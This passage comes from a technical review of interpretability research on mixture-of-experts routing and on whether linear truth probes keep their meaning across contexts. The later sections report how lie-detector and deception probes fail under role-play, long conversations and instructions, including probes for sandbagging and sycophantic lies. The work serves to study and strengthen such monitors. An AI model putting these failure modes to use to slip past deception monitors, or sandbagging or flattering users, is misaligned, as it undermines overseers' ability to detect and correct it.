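where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and q_i is the average weight the router gives it. If every token in a batch had the scores above, the loss would be 4 × (0.64 + 0.24) = 3.52. If the router used all four experts equally, each would get half the tokens and an average weight of 0.25, and the loss would be 2.

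The effect of this loss depends on which tokens the averages cover. Suppose a batch contains a computer program and a contract of equal length. The router sends every token of the program to experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.5 each, and every token of the contract to experts 3 and 4 with the same weights. Over the whole batch, all four experts receive the same number of tokens, so the loss is 2. Calculating the loss for each document separately and averaging the results gives 4, the highest possible value. The second method therefore penalises the router for sending different kinds of document to different experts, which is how the experts would specialise.

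*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that many training frameworks worked in nearly this way, because they calculated the loss over a micro-batch, the handful of sequences that one group of processors handles at a time. Qiu and colleagues pooled the counts across processors so that the loss covered many more sequences. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, increasing the number of sequences from 4 to 512 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.17 to 8.04 and raised the MMLU score from 41.6 to 43.5. With micro-batches, no expert handled more than 15 per cent of the tokens in code or mathematics, while with the larger batches many experts handled over 20 per cent of the tokens in mathematics.

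The larger batches contained more tokens as well as more varied ones. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues calculated the loss on random samples that were as small as a micro-batch but drawn from the whole batch. The improvement was almost the same, so it came mainly from the variety of the tokens.

Another method adjusts the selection directly. The developers of DeepSeek-V3, as they explain in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), mainly balance the load without an extra loss. They add a bias b_i to each expert's score before selecting the top k, and keep updating it:

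b_i ← b_i + η sign(n̄ − n_i)

Here n_i is the number of tokens expert i received, n̄ is the average over experts and η is a small step size, so the bias rises for underused experts and falls for overused ones. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a weak form of the older method, a loss on each sequence. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the bias method, too, worked much better when the counts covered more sequences.

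### Reports of experts for domains, words and tasks

The strongest reports of specialisation concern domains, such as scientific papers or computer code. *OLMoE* measures an expert's specialisation in a domain as the share of that domain's tokens the router sends to it. Chance is 12.5 per cent, because the router selects eight of 64 experts for each token. One expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from arXiv papers, and many other experts were well above or below chance on particular domains. The model used its experts much more evenly on general web text.

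The experts in Mixtral, an earlier model with eight experts per layer, hardly specialised by domain. The OLMoE team suggests this is because Mixtral's developers started from a trained dense model, so all its experts started out identical. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) reports evidence of domain-specific experts in ten models with up to 120 billion parameters.

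An expert can score high for a domain on OLMoE's specialisation measure even if most of the tokens it processes come from other domains. Suppose arXiv makes up 1 per cent of all tokens, and an expert receives every arXiv token and 12.5 per cent of the rest. Its specialisation in arXiv is 100 per cent, but only about 7 per cent of the tokens it processes come from arXiv.

Other studies found that experts specialise in something narrower. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that few experts in its model preferred a domain, but certain tokens nearly always went to the same few experts, whatever the context. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in small tasks. For each expert, they collected the passages where it added the largest vector to the residual stream and asked a language model to describe what the expert does. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets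 in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An expert in another model responds to "and" in phrases such as "boots and the like" and raises the probability of "like".

A second language model then used each description to predict which passages the expert was active in. For most experts it scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of active passages the model finds with the share of its picks that are right. This test was easy because the expert was active in half of the passages, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67. The active passages were also among those where the expert had its largest effect, so a description could fit them well and miss most of what the expert does in other passages.

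### Similar representations go to similar experts

A mathematical argument explains why experts might seem to specialise in domains. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router is linear. For any two tokens i and j, they prove that

‖Ph_i − Ph_j‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h_i − h_j)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h_i − h_j)‖.

Π keeps only the directions along which the model's representations vary most. ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can magnify a difference along those directions, and the last term covers all other directions. If most of the variation lies in the main directions, the last term is small, so two tokens with similar representations must get similar scores. They will usually go to the same experts, but a small difference can change the selection when two experts are nearly tied for the last place.

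The bound doesn't rule out similar scores for distant representations. If the rows of P for two experts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the representations (1, 0) and (1, 5) both get the scores 1 and −1, even though they are far apart. A real router computes only a few dozen or a few hundred scores from a vector with thousands of dimensions, so most differences between representations don't affect the scores. In measurements of five models, similar representations got similar scores, while distant ones got either similar or different scores. The paper's abstract calls similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but these results support only "sufficient".

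Similarity between representations accounts for many reports of domain experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 passages of web text with 100 passages of mathematics. Two passages tended to have less similar representations if they came from different collections, and passages with less similar representations tended to be less similar in which experts they used. An expert may therefore receive a lot of mathematics simply because mathematical texts lie close together in the model's representation space.

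They also conclude that specialisation is a property of this space and not of the routing architecture. This conclusion is stronger than the bound supports, because the bound also depends on the router's weights. Training shapes the router and the representations together, and Qiu and colleagues changed how much experts specialised by altering only the load-balancing loss.

A second proof in the same paper may explain that effect. It writes each representation in a batch as h_i = μ + ξ_i, where μ is shared and ξ_i varies. When the load is nearly balanced, μ must add almost the same amount to every expert's score, so it has almost no influence on the routing. For example, adding 3 to each of the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 leaves all the weights unchanged. In a small batch of only computer code, μ probably includes whatever marks the text as code, and balancing would train the router not to use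 it. The proof assumes small scores and considers only the balancing loss, so in real training the effect can only be partial.

Context also affects routing. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in the first layer whether the surrounding text was about everyday life or programming, but the two sets of experts diverged in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave similar results. This contradicts OpenMoE's finding that routing does not depend on context, which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to that model's insufficient training. The modular and geometric descriptions are compatible here, because context moves the word's representation and the router selects different experts based on the new position.

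### Why the routing is hard to interpret

If experts specialised in particular kinds of problem, two solutions to the same problem should use mostly the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this on solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote to 30 competition mathematics questions. They ran the solutions through three MoE models and recorded the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the routing in each one. Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60 per cent on average, measured in the same way as the overlap between circuits. Solutions to different questions by the same model overlapped about as much.

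So the way a solution was written affected the routing about as much as the question did. The question still mattered, because repeated solutions by one model to one question overlapped considerably more. All the texts were mathematical, so the experiment can't rule out that experts specialise in domains as broad as mathematics.

How a model routes a prompt is also a poor guide to how it routes the answer. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts. When the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model's prediction error rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts but by much more on the text of its answers. They suspect that the last layers were already preparing the opening words of the answer, which hardly vary in this model. A non-reasoning model showed no comparable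 convergence in routing across prompts.

### Scattered collections of features

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked more closely at what leads the router to select an expert. They argue that each expert must handle several narrow topics or patterns, because text contains far more of these than a layer has experts. They propose that each expert's topics are unrelated, and call such a collection a "superposed" specialisation, after superposition, in which unrelated features share the same neurons. If experts specialised in domains, each expert's topics should instead be related, as anatomy and diseases are.

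The researchers used features from sparse autoencoders to represent the narrow topics. For each expert, they estimated how much removing each feature would affect whether the router selected that expert, and kept the 20 features with the largest effects. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. They then counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

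| | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|
| Prediction if each expert had a single domain | 1 |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | 10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 |
| 20 features assigned at random | 16.6 |

The features of a typical expert are therefore scattered, though less than they would be by chance. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs", and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

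Both ends of this scale are slightly off. A broad domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so a prediction of exactly 1 is too strict, and a looser one makes the results look less damaging to domain specialisation. The figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. With unequal clusters, random features would fall into fewer of them, which makes the results look closer to chance. Even so, it's hard to see how one domain could account for 11 of the 50 clusters.

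Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why the same expert might handle unrelated topics. The first is that features that are often active together would interfere with each other if they shared an expert's neurons. Spices and preprocessor directives rarely occur together, so they can share neurons with little interference, and the expert can then apply a different transformation to each.

Their second reason is load balancing. Even when a small batch contains text from only a few domains, the loss spreads its tokens over all the experts, so each domain's tokens go to many experts and each expert receives tokens from many domains. This applies to OLMoE, whose developers balanced the load within micro-batches, but OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss. The study didn't test either explanation directly. Repeating the cluster count on models that differ only in how they balance the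 load could test the second.

If experts have several unrelated roles, a good description should list them. Lasy and colleagues had a language model write such descriptions from examples grouped by feature. They then tested how well the descriptions predicted whether an expert was active on a passage, using passages of which only 15 per cent activated it. The average F1 score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for the method of Herbst and colleagues. Answering "active" every time would score 0.26. Listing several roles helps, but the descriptions still leave much of the routing unexplained.

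The two accounts can be reconciled. An expert's largest outputs may come from one of its roles, such as closing brackets, while the router also selects it for many others. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about studies in which an expert is more active on one language, or in which disabling a few experts changes whether a model refuses requests. These studies show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but they don't show that it has no other role.

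### A shared core of experts

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the routing goes to the same few experts in every domain. They sorted the questions in MMLU into nine domains, such as physics and law, and compared the experts that three models used most in each. The average overlap between the sets for two domains was 0.87. In the layers they highlight, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30 and 70 per cent of the routing weight. Committee members often handled words such as "the" and "which", while technical terms were spread over many other experts.

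They also suppressed the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. Doing so in an early, a middle and a late layer reduced the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to 12, 9 and 3 per cent respectively. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3 per cent to between 36 and 38 per cent. The committee clearly matters for answering these questions, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't suppress other experts for comparison, so suppressing those might do similar damage.

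How general the core appears depends on where they measured it. Unless otherwise stated, they recorded the routing only at the last token of each input. At the end of a multiple-choice question, the model has to do much the same thing whether the subject is physics or law, so one would expect similar routing. A core that took so much of the weight on every token would also be hard to reconcile with the even use of experts that *OLMoE* reports for general web text.

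Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages and again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They take this as evidence of a general core, but most members differed from those in the MMLU committees. The two sets of committees share one expert in eight of the 14 layers listed and none in the other six. This looks more like a separate core for each kind of input than one core for everything.

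Different texts probably still rely on some of the same components, since all text has grammar. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that shared experts reflect information common to the representations of different texts. Some developers deliberately add experts that process every token, as in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. *What Gets Activated* (2026) instead describes a few specialised experts and a majority that are broadly general.

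### EMO and a shared pool for each document

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to make experts form useful groups by changing how they train the model. Their method relies on the tokens of a document usually belonging to one domain. During training, the router averages its weights over all the tokens in a document, and the d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool. Each token can then use only experts from this pool. Training uses no domain labels, and different documents can have different pools.

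A load-balancing loss on each micro-batch pushes a document's tokens towards different experts, while the pool restricts them to a shared set. This conflict made training unstable, so the researchers balanced the load over many documents, as Qiu and colleagues recommend. They also drew the pool size d at random for each document, because a model trained with a fixed size did badly when they later kept a different number of experts.

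The researchers trained EMO and a standard MoE with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. Both models have 128 experts per layer, one of them always active, and use about 1 billion of their 14 billion parameters on each token. With all experts available, the two models scored as follows.

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
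| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min say that EMO matches the standard model. It is slightly ahead on MMLU and up to 1.9 points behind on the other four benchmarks, so the constraint may slightly reduce performance.

The difference appears when only some of the experts remain. For each domain in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the researchers ranked the experts by their average routing weight on a few example questions and removed the lowest-ranked. With 25 per cent of the experts kept, EMO's score fell by about 1 point and the standard model's by about 10. With 12.5 per cent kept, the scores fell by about 3 and 15 points. A 10-point loss is severe because the standard model starts only about 17 points above the 25 that guessing would score on MMLU's four-choice questions. A more elaborate way of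 choosing the experts didn't prevent the standard model's large losses.

The researchers also clustered tokens by which experts processed them. The standard model's clusters were grammatical categories such as prepositions or definite articles, while EMO's were topics such as health or US politics. A standard model therefore spreads a medical text over many clusters, and removing most of its experts damages the processing of nearly every sentence.

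This is the best evidence so far that routing can produce modules that match human domains. But the modules are groups of experts, and an individual expert in EMO may still have several unrelated roles. The experiments tested only whether a group is sufficient for its domain. To show a double dissociation, researchers would have to remove the mathematics group and find that the model could still answer history questions, then do the reverse. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest disabling groups, for example to withhold risky biomedical knowledge, but they didn't test it.

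One result is some evidence that each group of experts holds the knowledge for one domain. In MMLU's miscellaneous category, "other", EMO's reduced versions did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. If knowledge is divided by domain, a small selection of experts should do poorly on questions from many domains. The averages for reduced models leave this category out, so they measure how EMO performs on a specific subject and not in general use.

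### What follows for dense networks

An ordinary dense network has no router, but its units do something similar. Leaving out constant terms, one can write an MLP block with ReLU units as

y = Σ ReLU(w_j·h) u_j.

Unit j reads from the direction w_j and writes to the direction u_j, but only if w_j·h is positive. Each unit is in effect a tiny expert whose own input weights determine whether it is active. The argument about routers also applies here, with the matrix of all the w_j in place of P, so similar representations will produce similar activity in the units. Finding that mathematical texts activate a characteristic set of units is therefore weak evidence of a module for mathematics, in a dense network as in an MoE.

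The standard MoE in the EMO experiments also shows that a model can use few of its parts on each token and still need many more for a whole domain. It used about 6 per cent of its experts on each token, but performed badly on a single domain when limited to 25 per cent of them. Bushnaq and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of the subcomponents in their dense model mattered at any one token, but this alone doesn't show that a small, fixed set would be enough for a domain such as law or medicine.

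There is some evidence that neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than neurons in dense networks. Herbst and colleagues trained probes for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, on sets of one to 64 neurons. In 12 models, single neurons in experts identified the concepts better than single neurons in dense networks, and the gap was larger in models that selected a smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters on each token. The comparison somewhat favours MoEs, because the researchers used the best expert in the best layer and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

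Sparse weights had a similar effect in Gao and colleagues' transformers, where circuits became much smaller. But an expert with clearer neurons isn't necessarily a module. As Lasy and colleagues point out, an expert could keep its features on separate neurons and still receive unrelated topics. Like an MLP block in a dense model, an expert may be too large to have a single function.

The scattered routing of standard MoEs isn't good evidence that dense networks are equally scattered, because it may partly result from load balancing. Nobody trains a dense network to use all its units equally on every batch. Ordinary training also doesn't restrict the tokens of one document to a limited set of units, the way EMO's pool restricts them to a limited set of experts. EMO and the standard MoE had the same architecture and training data, but only EMO could work with a quarter of its experts.

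## Whether a direction keeps its meaning when the context changes

In the two-cue network, a probe that reads s1 correctly under one cue always returns 0 under the other. Truth probes, steering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could fail in a similar way, because all three rely on a direction found in some contexts meaning the same in others. Researchers often train truth probes on short statements but may want to apply them at the end of a long conversation. Steering often adds the same vector at every turn, and an SAE gives each feature one direction for all text.

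The assumption that a direction keeps its meaning fails if the network starts to encode a property along a new direction, because the old probe then measures something else. But a probe can also misclassify statements while its direction keeps its meaning. For example, if the model comes to represent a false statement as true, that statement's representation could move along the direction, and the probe would label it true.

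### A factuality probe on "opposite day"

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a direction for factuality over conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions and balanced them so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the word "yes". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

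The researchers gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream while it processed the answer. They then trained a logistic regression on the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. This method shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't give.

If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

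margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the other one, and the sum runs over all the questions. Suppose that for the question about sound, "no" scores 3 and "yes" scores −2, which adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, and the probe now favours the wrong answer. If both scores instead fall by 4, to −1 and −6, the contribution is still 5. But a monitor that flags every negative score would now flag the correct answer too.

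In the first experiment, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gives false answers in two more exchanges. Without this prompt, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to science questions outside its training data. After the first exchange the separation was much weaker, and after the later exchanges it was reversed. A direction for ethics also reversed, and a different model, Qwen3 14B, gave similar but noisier results.

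Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to identify the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the factual one. They therefore retrained it on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling all answers by the facts. A probe that followed the expected answer would get the opposite-day examples wrong. They used the retrained probe in their main experiments on longer conversations.

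### Conversations that change the model's answers

One of these conversations, taken from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers inserted both scripts as if Gemma had written them. They then tested generic questions and questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The right answer to that question is open to dispute, and they chose the chakras conversation partly because its questions should have less ambiguous answers.

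The table shows how often the model itself answered correctly, next to the sign of the margin. The opposite-day row uses the original probe.

| Questions | Context | Model's accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Opposite day | 11.8% | Negative |
| General facts | Consciousness conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Chakras conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
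| Consciousness | None | 86.4% | Positive |
| Consciousness | Consciousness conversation | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% | Positive |
| Chakras | Chakras conversation | 0% | Negative |

The retrained probe therefore reversed on the topic of each conversation but not on general facts. The model's answers changed with the probe in each case, so the probe was not detecting a hidden disagreement between what the model represented and what it said.

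The margin reversed in a similar way when Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's side of the consciousness conversation, rather than being shown a replay. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. Adding a scripted exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers, moved the margin for the chakras questions part of the way back, but not above zero.

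Stories had much weaker effects than the conversations. The margin hardly changed after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had somewhat more effect. The reversals were also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the largest one, and the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it uses context less.

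In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that predicted whether the correct answer was "yes". Without a conversation, steering along it made the model say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it say "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, it made the model say "yes" more often again, so steering that works in one long context may fail in another.

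The researchers acknowledge that they used few conversations and concepts, and that asking a question might change the model's representations. The steering experiment doesn't test the direction that reversed, because the factuality probe reads a token that comes after the model's answer. They also didn't identify the mechanism behind the reversal.

### Belief, role or a mistaken label

One interpretation is that the model changed its beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model answers or does after context has accumulated. Gemma's beliefs shifted by this definition, but the accuracies alone are enough to show this. The stronger claim that the model became convinced of something fits poorly with the scripted argument, where the margin reversed from one message to the next.

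Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the model was playing a role. This explains why a replayed script had much the same effect as a live conversation, and why stories, which the model told without taking part in them, had a smaller effect. But role-playing is more a description than a mechanism, and it leaves open what the probe was measuring.

The direction may never have stood for factuality. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gives a simple example of a wrong label. Each prompt gave one fact about each of two people, A and B, and then asked about one of them. The study measured how the representation changed when the question switched from A to B. This change pointed in nearly the same direction for new names (average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.93), but it reversed when B's fact came first. The direction therefore runs from the person mentioned first to the person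 mentioned second, and it kept that meaning in both orders. Someone who had tested only one order might have called it the direction from A to B.

Something similar could explain the factuality results. On opposite day, the speaker knows the facts and states the opposite, while the character in the chakras conversation seems to believe its claims. A probe for what the current speaker believes would therefore remain accurate through the opposite-day training but still reverse in the chakras conversation. The role account and the mistaken label would then be the same explanation.

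von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of confusion directly. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed both the true and the false answer under the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't tell them apart by recognising the prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tried did badly.

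To find out why, they wrote three sets of questions that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one set, the false answer was the more likely one, and in another it matched the character's private belief. In the third, the false answer followed an instruction that the true answer broke. For instance, when the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the options were "(13)" and "[11]". Each earlier probe failed on at least one set. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three and also gave the best separation under role-play.

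The new probe shows that a model playing a character can still encode, in a linearly readable form, what it would say as an ordinary assistant. This makes it more plausible that the mistaken label explains the reversals in Gemma. But these tests set the character with a short prompt. Running the new probe on the chakras conversation would show whether the probe also works when a role has built up over many turns.

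### Generic facts as a stable core

Defenders of probes can point to the generic facts, which stayed on the correct side of the direction through both long conversations. If the direction had lost its meaning, these answers should have become mixed up too. It seems more likely that the direction kept its meaning for most facts, while the claims under discussion moved along it.

Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer for their probe partly by how well it classified generic questions after the conversations, which favours finding stability on those questions. However, the pattern held across most later layers. The core had limits. After the chakras conversation, the model's accuracy on basic questions about its own identity fell from 90.0 to 63.3 per cent. The added self-criticism reduced the margin on generic facts, though the model still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

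Stability also depends on how researchers find the direction. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels. It takes an affirmed version x⁺ and a denied version x⁻ of each statement and trains a probe p to give them probabilities that add up to 1. As Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, the method minimises the average over all statements of

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

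The second term of the loss penalises a probe that always outputs 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping the first pair to 0.1 and 0.9 also gives 0.01, so the loss is low whenever the answers are confident and consistent, whether or not they are true. Schouten and colleagues cite a proof that a probe for an arbitrary property can reach the same loss as a truth probe.

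Lampinen and colleagues ran this method 100 times and kept the 70 probes that got at least 90 per cent of the generic questions right without a conversation. After a conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on generic questions. So not every direction that was accurate at first showed the stable core found with the supervised probe.

The best evidence for a shared truth direction comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

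Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of lie worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and on a set in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the data did well on every set. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions with many degrees of generality coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind of lie may miss the general ones.

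This general probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on, so it may not detect new kinds. It also can't represent literal truth, because Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies when the user expects dishonesty. The probe's output therefore has to depend on what the user expects.

They also found a better way of comparing probes. Two probes can look unrelated because they differ along directions in which the data barely vary. The researchers corrected for this by using the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

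cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Suppose the data have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along the other, and two probes point along (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. The corrected cosine, which weights each axis by its variance, is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, so the probes will usually agree. Across pairs of datasets, the corrected measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The angle between two truth directions is therefore weak evidence unless researchers also test whether the probes transfer.

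Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found more evidence that training a probe can produce a poor direction when a better one exists. Their probe, trained on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.706 on deceptive reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. They then searched the 100 main axes of variation in the training data for a subset that would transfer better. With 8 to 15 axes, a probe trained on the same role-play examples scored about 0.93 on insider trading and 0.83 on sandbagging.

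The search used labelled examples of the new kinds of deception, which a developer might not have. When a language model instead chose axes based on its descriptions of what they seemed to encode, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. So a transferable subspace existed for both kinds, but without labels it was much harder to find for sandbagging.

It is less clear whether the network uses such general directions. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and an incorrect one. Steering with domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small, but they suggest that a direction can work well for a probe even if it isn't the one that shapes the model's answers.

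### Premises and instructions

A direction can also reverse its meaning without any conversation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. The early direction apparently depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, and a general truth direction emerged only in later layers.

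Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple facts with and without the question "Is the following correct?" in front. The two probes were almost orthogonal, and in some layers the probe trained without the question did much worse on prompts that included it. But adding the question also made probes trained on arithmetic better at judging facts. Probes also had trouble with harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 when there were five cities, although a probe trained on five cities scored 0.82. The models tested had up to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

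A truth probe should respond to relevant context, because context can change what is true. Schouten and colleagues gave models a premise about a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by the claim that the children are wet. The premise should raise the probe's score for the claim. Their probes generally did respond to premises, but often to unrelated ones too. Moving the premise's representation along the truth direction also changed the score for the claim that followed, which is some evidence that the model uses the direction to draw inferences.

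Two other studies report similar-looking results that are harder to interpret. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to be deceptive. Llama 3.1 8B then judged only 10 per cent of simple statements correctly, against 97 per cent under a neutral prompt. Probes could predict its answer under either prompt, and they suggest that the factual information survives until a late step reverses the output. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt. If the model nearly always says the opposite of the truth, a probe that predicts its answers could be detecting either the truth or the planned reply.

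*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compares a statement's "truth vectors" with and without a supporting passage. Adarsh and colleagues obtained each vector by telling the model to support or refute the statement and subtracting the "false" representation from the "true" one. The angle between the two vectors was near 90 degrees in early layers. It fell in the middle layers but never reached zero, and it was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. Swapping the "true" and "false" labels would reverse both vectors and leave the angle the same, so the angle measures how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting, regardless of which is correct.

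Some probes do transfer to new contexts. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements were generally better at classifying answers to MMLU questions than probes trained on MMLU itself.

### Steering over many turns

A direction could also drift gradually during a conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a new direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Each direction was most similar to those from neighbouring turns, and similarity increased as the discussion went on, so the direction seems to stabilise rather than reverse. A probe trained only on the first turn might do badly on later ones, which is why the study pooled all the turns.

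Steering effects vary more. *Model vs. User* (2026) measured the values that models expressed over ten turns. In one condition, a model's score for the intended value fell from 2.10 in the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 in later turns. In Llama-70B the score declined steadily from 1.13 to 0.40, while in Llama-8B it stayed between 0.55 and 0.83. Averaging the scores over the conversation would hide these differences.

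The effect of steering may fade even if the direction keeps its meaning, because the values these models expressed also drifted without steering. Steering can also fail because the model starts to repeat itself. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), this repetition reduced the share of fluent replies about the intended concept from 36 per cent at first to 10 per cent after 20 turns, with a standard method that adds one difference vector.

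The score for the study's own method, tested on five concepts in Qwen3-8B, declined only from 93 to 80 per cent. The share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95 to 98 per cent, so the decline was in fluency. Some interventions can evidently keep their intended effect for 20 turns. But the follow-up questions were neutral and did not push the model towards a new role.

### The stationarity assumption in sparse autoencoders

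An SAE processes each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this amounts to an assumption about language. In Bayesian terms, a penalty on active features is a prior belief that most features are inactive. Since training adds up the penalties for all T tokens, the prior for the whole text is a product:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ‖z₁‖₁) × … × exp(−λ‖z_T‖₁)

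Under this prior, the features at one token are independent of those at every other token. The prior is also stationary (the same at every position), so a text should need about as many features at its thousandth word as at its first.

Lubana and colleagues found that language model activations occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, and that the correlations between tokens depend on their position. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's representation. They also proved that a sparse autoencoder with too few active features has to use different features for nearby points, which splits up curves and surfaces.

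The prior is a preference and not a strict rule, since an SAE can still produce correlated features if this improves its reconstructions. It is therefore an empirical question how much information about context SAEs lose. To investigate this, the researchers developed an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation vector into two parts:

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t

An attention layer computes the predictable part, z_p,t, from the earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder as the novel part, z_n,t, and only this part has to be sparse. On web text, the method reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations as accurately as the best standard SAE.

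The researchers split the activations into a part that changes slowly over a text and a part that changes quickly, then measured how similar each kind of code was to each part on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

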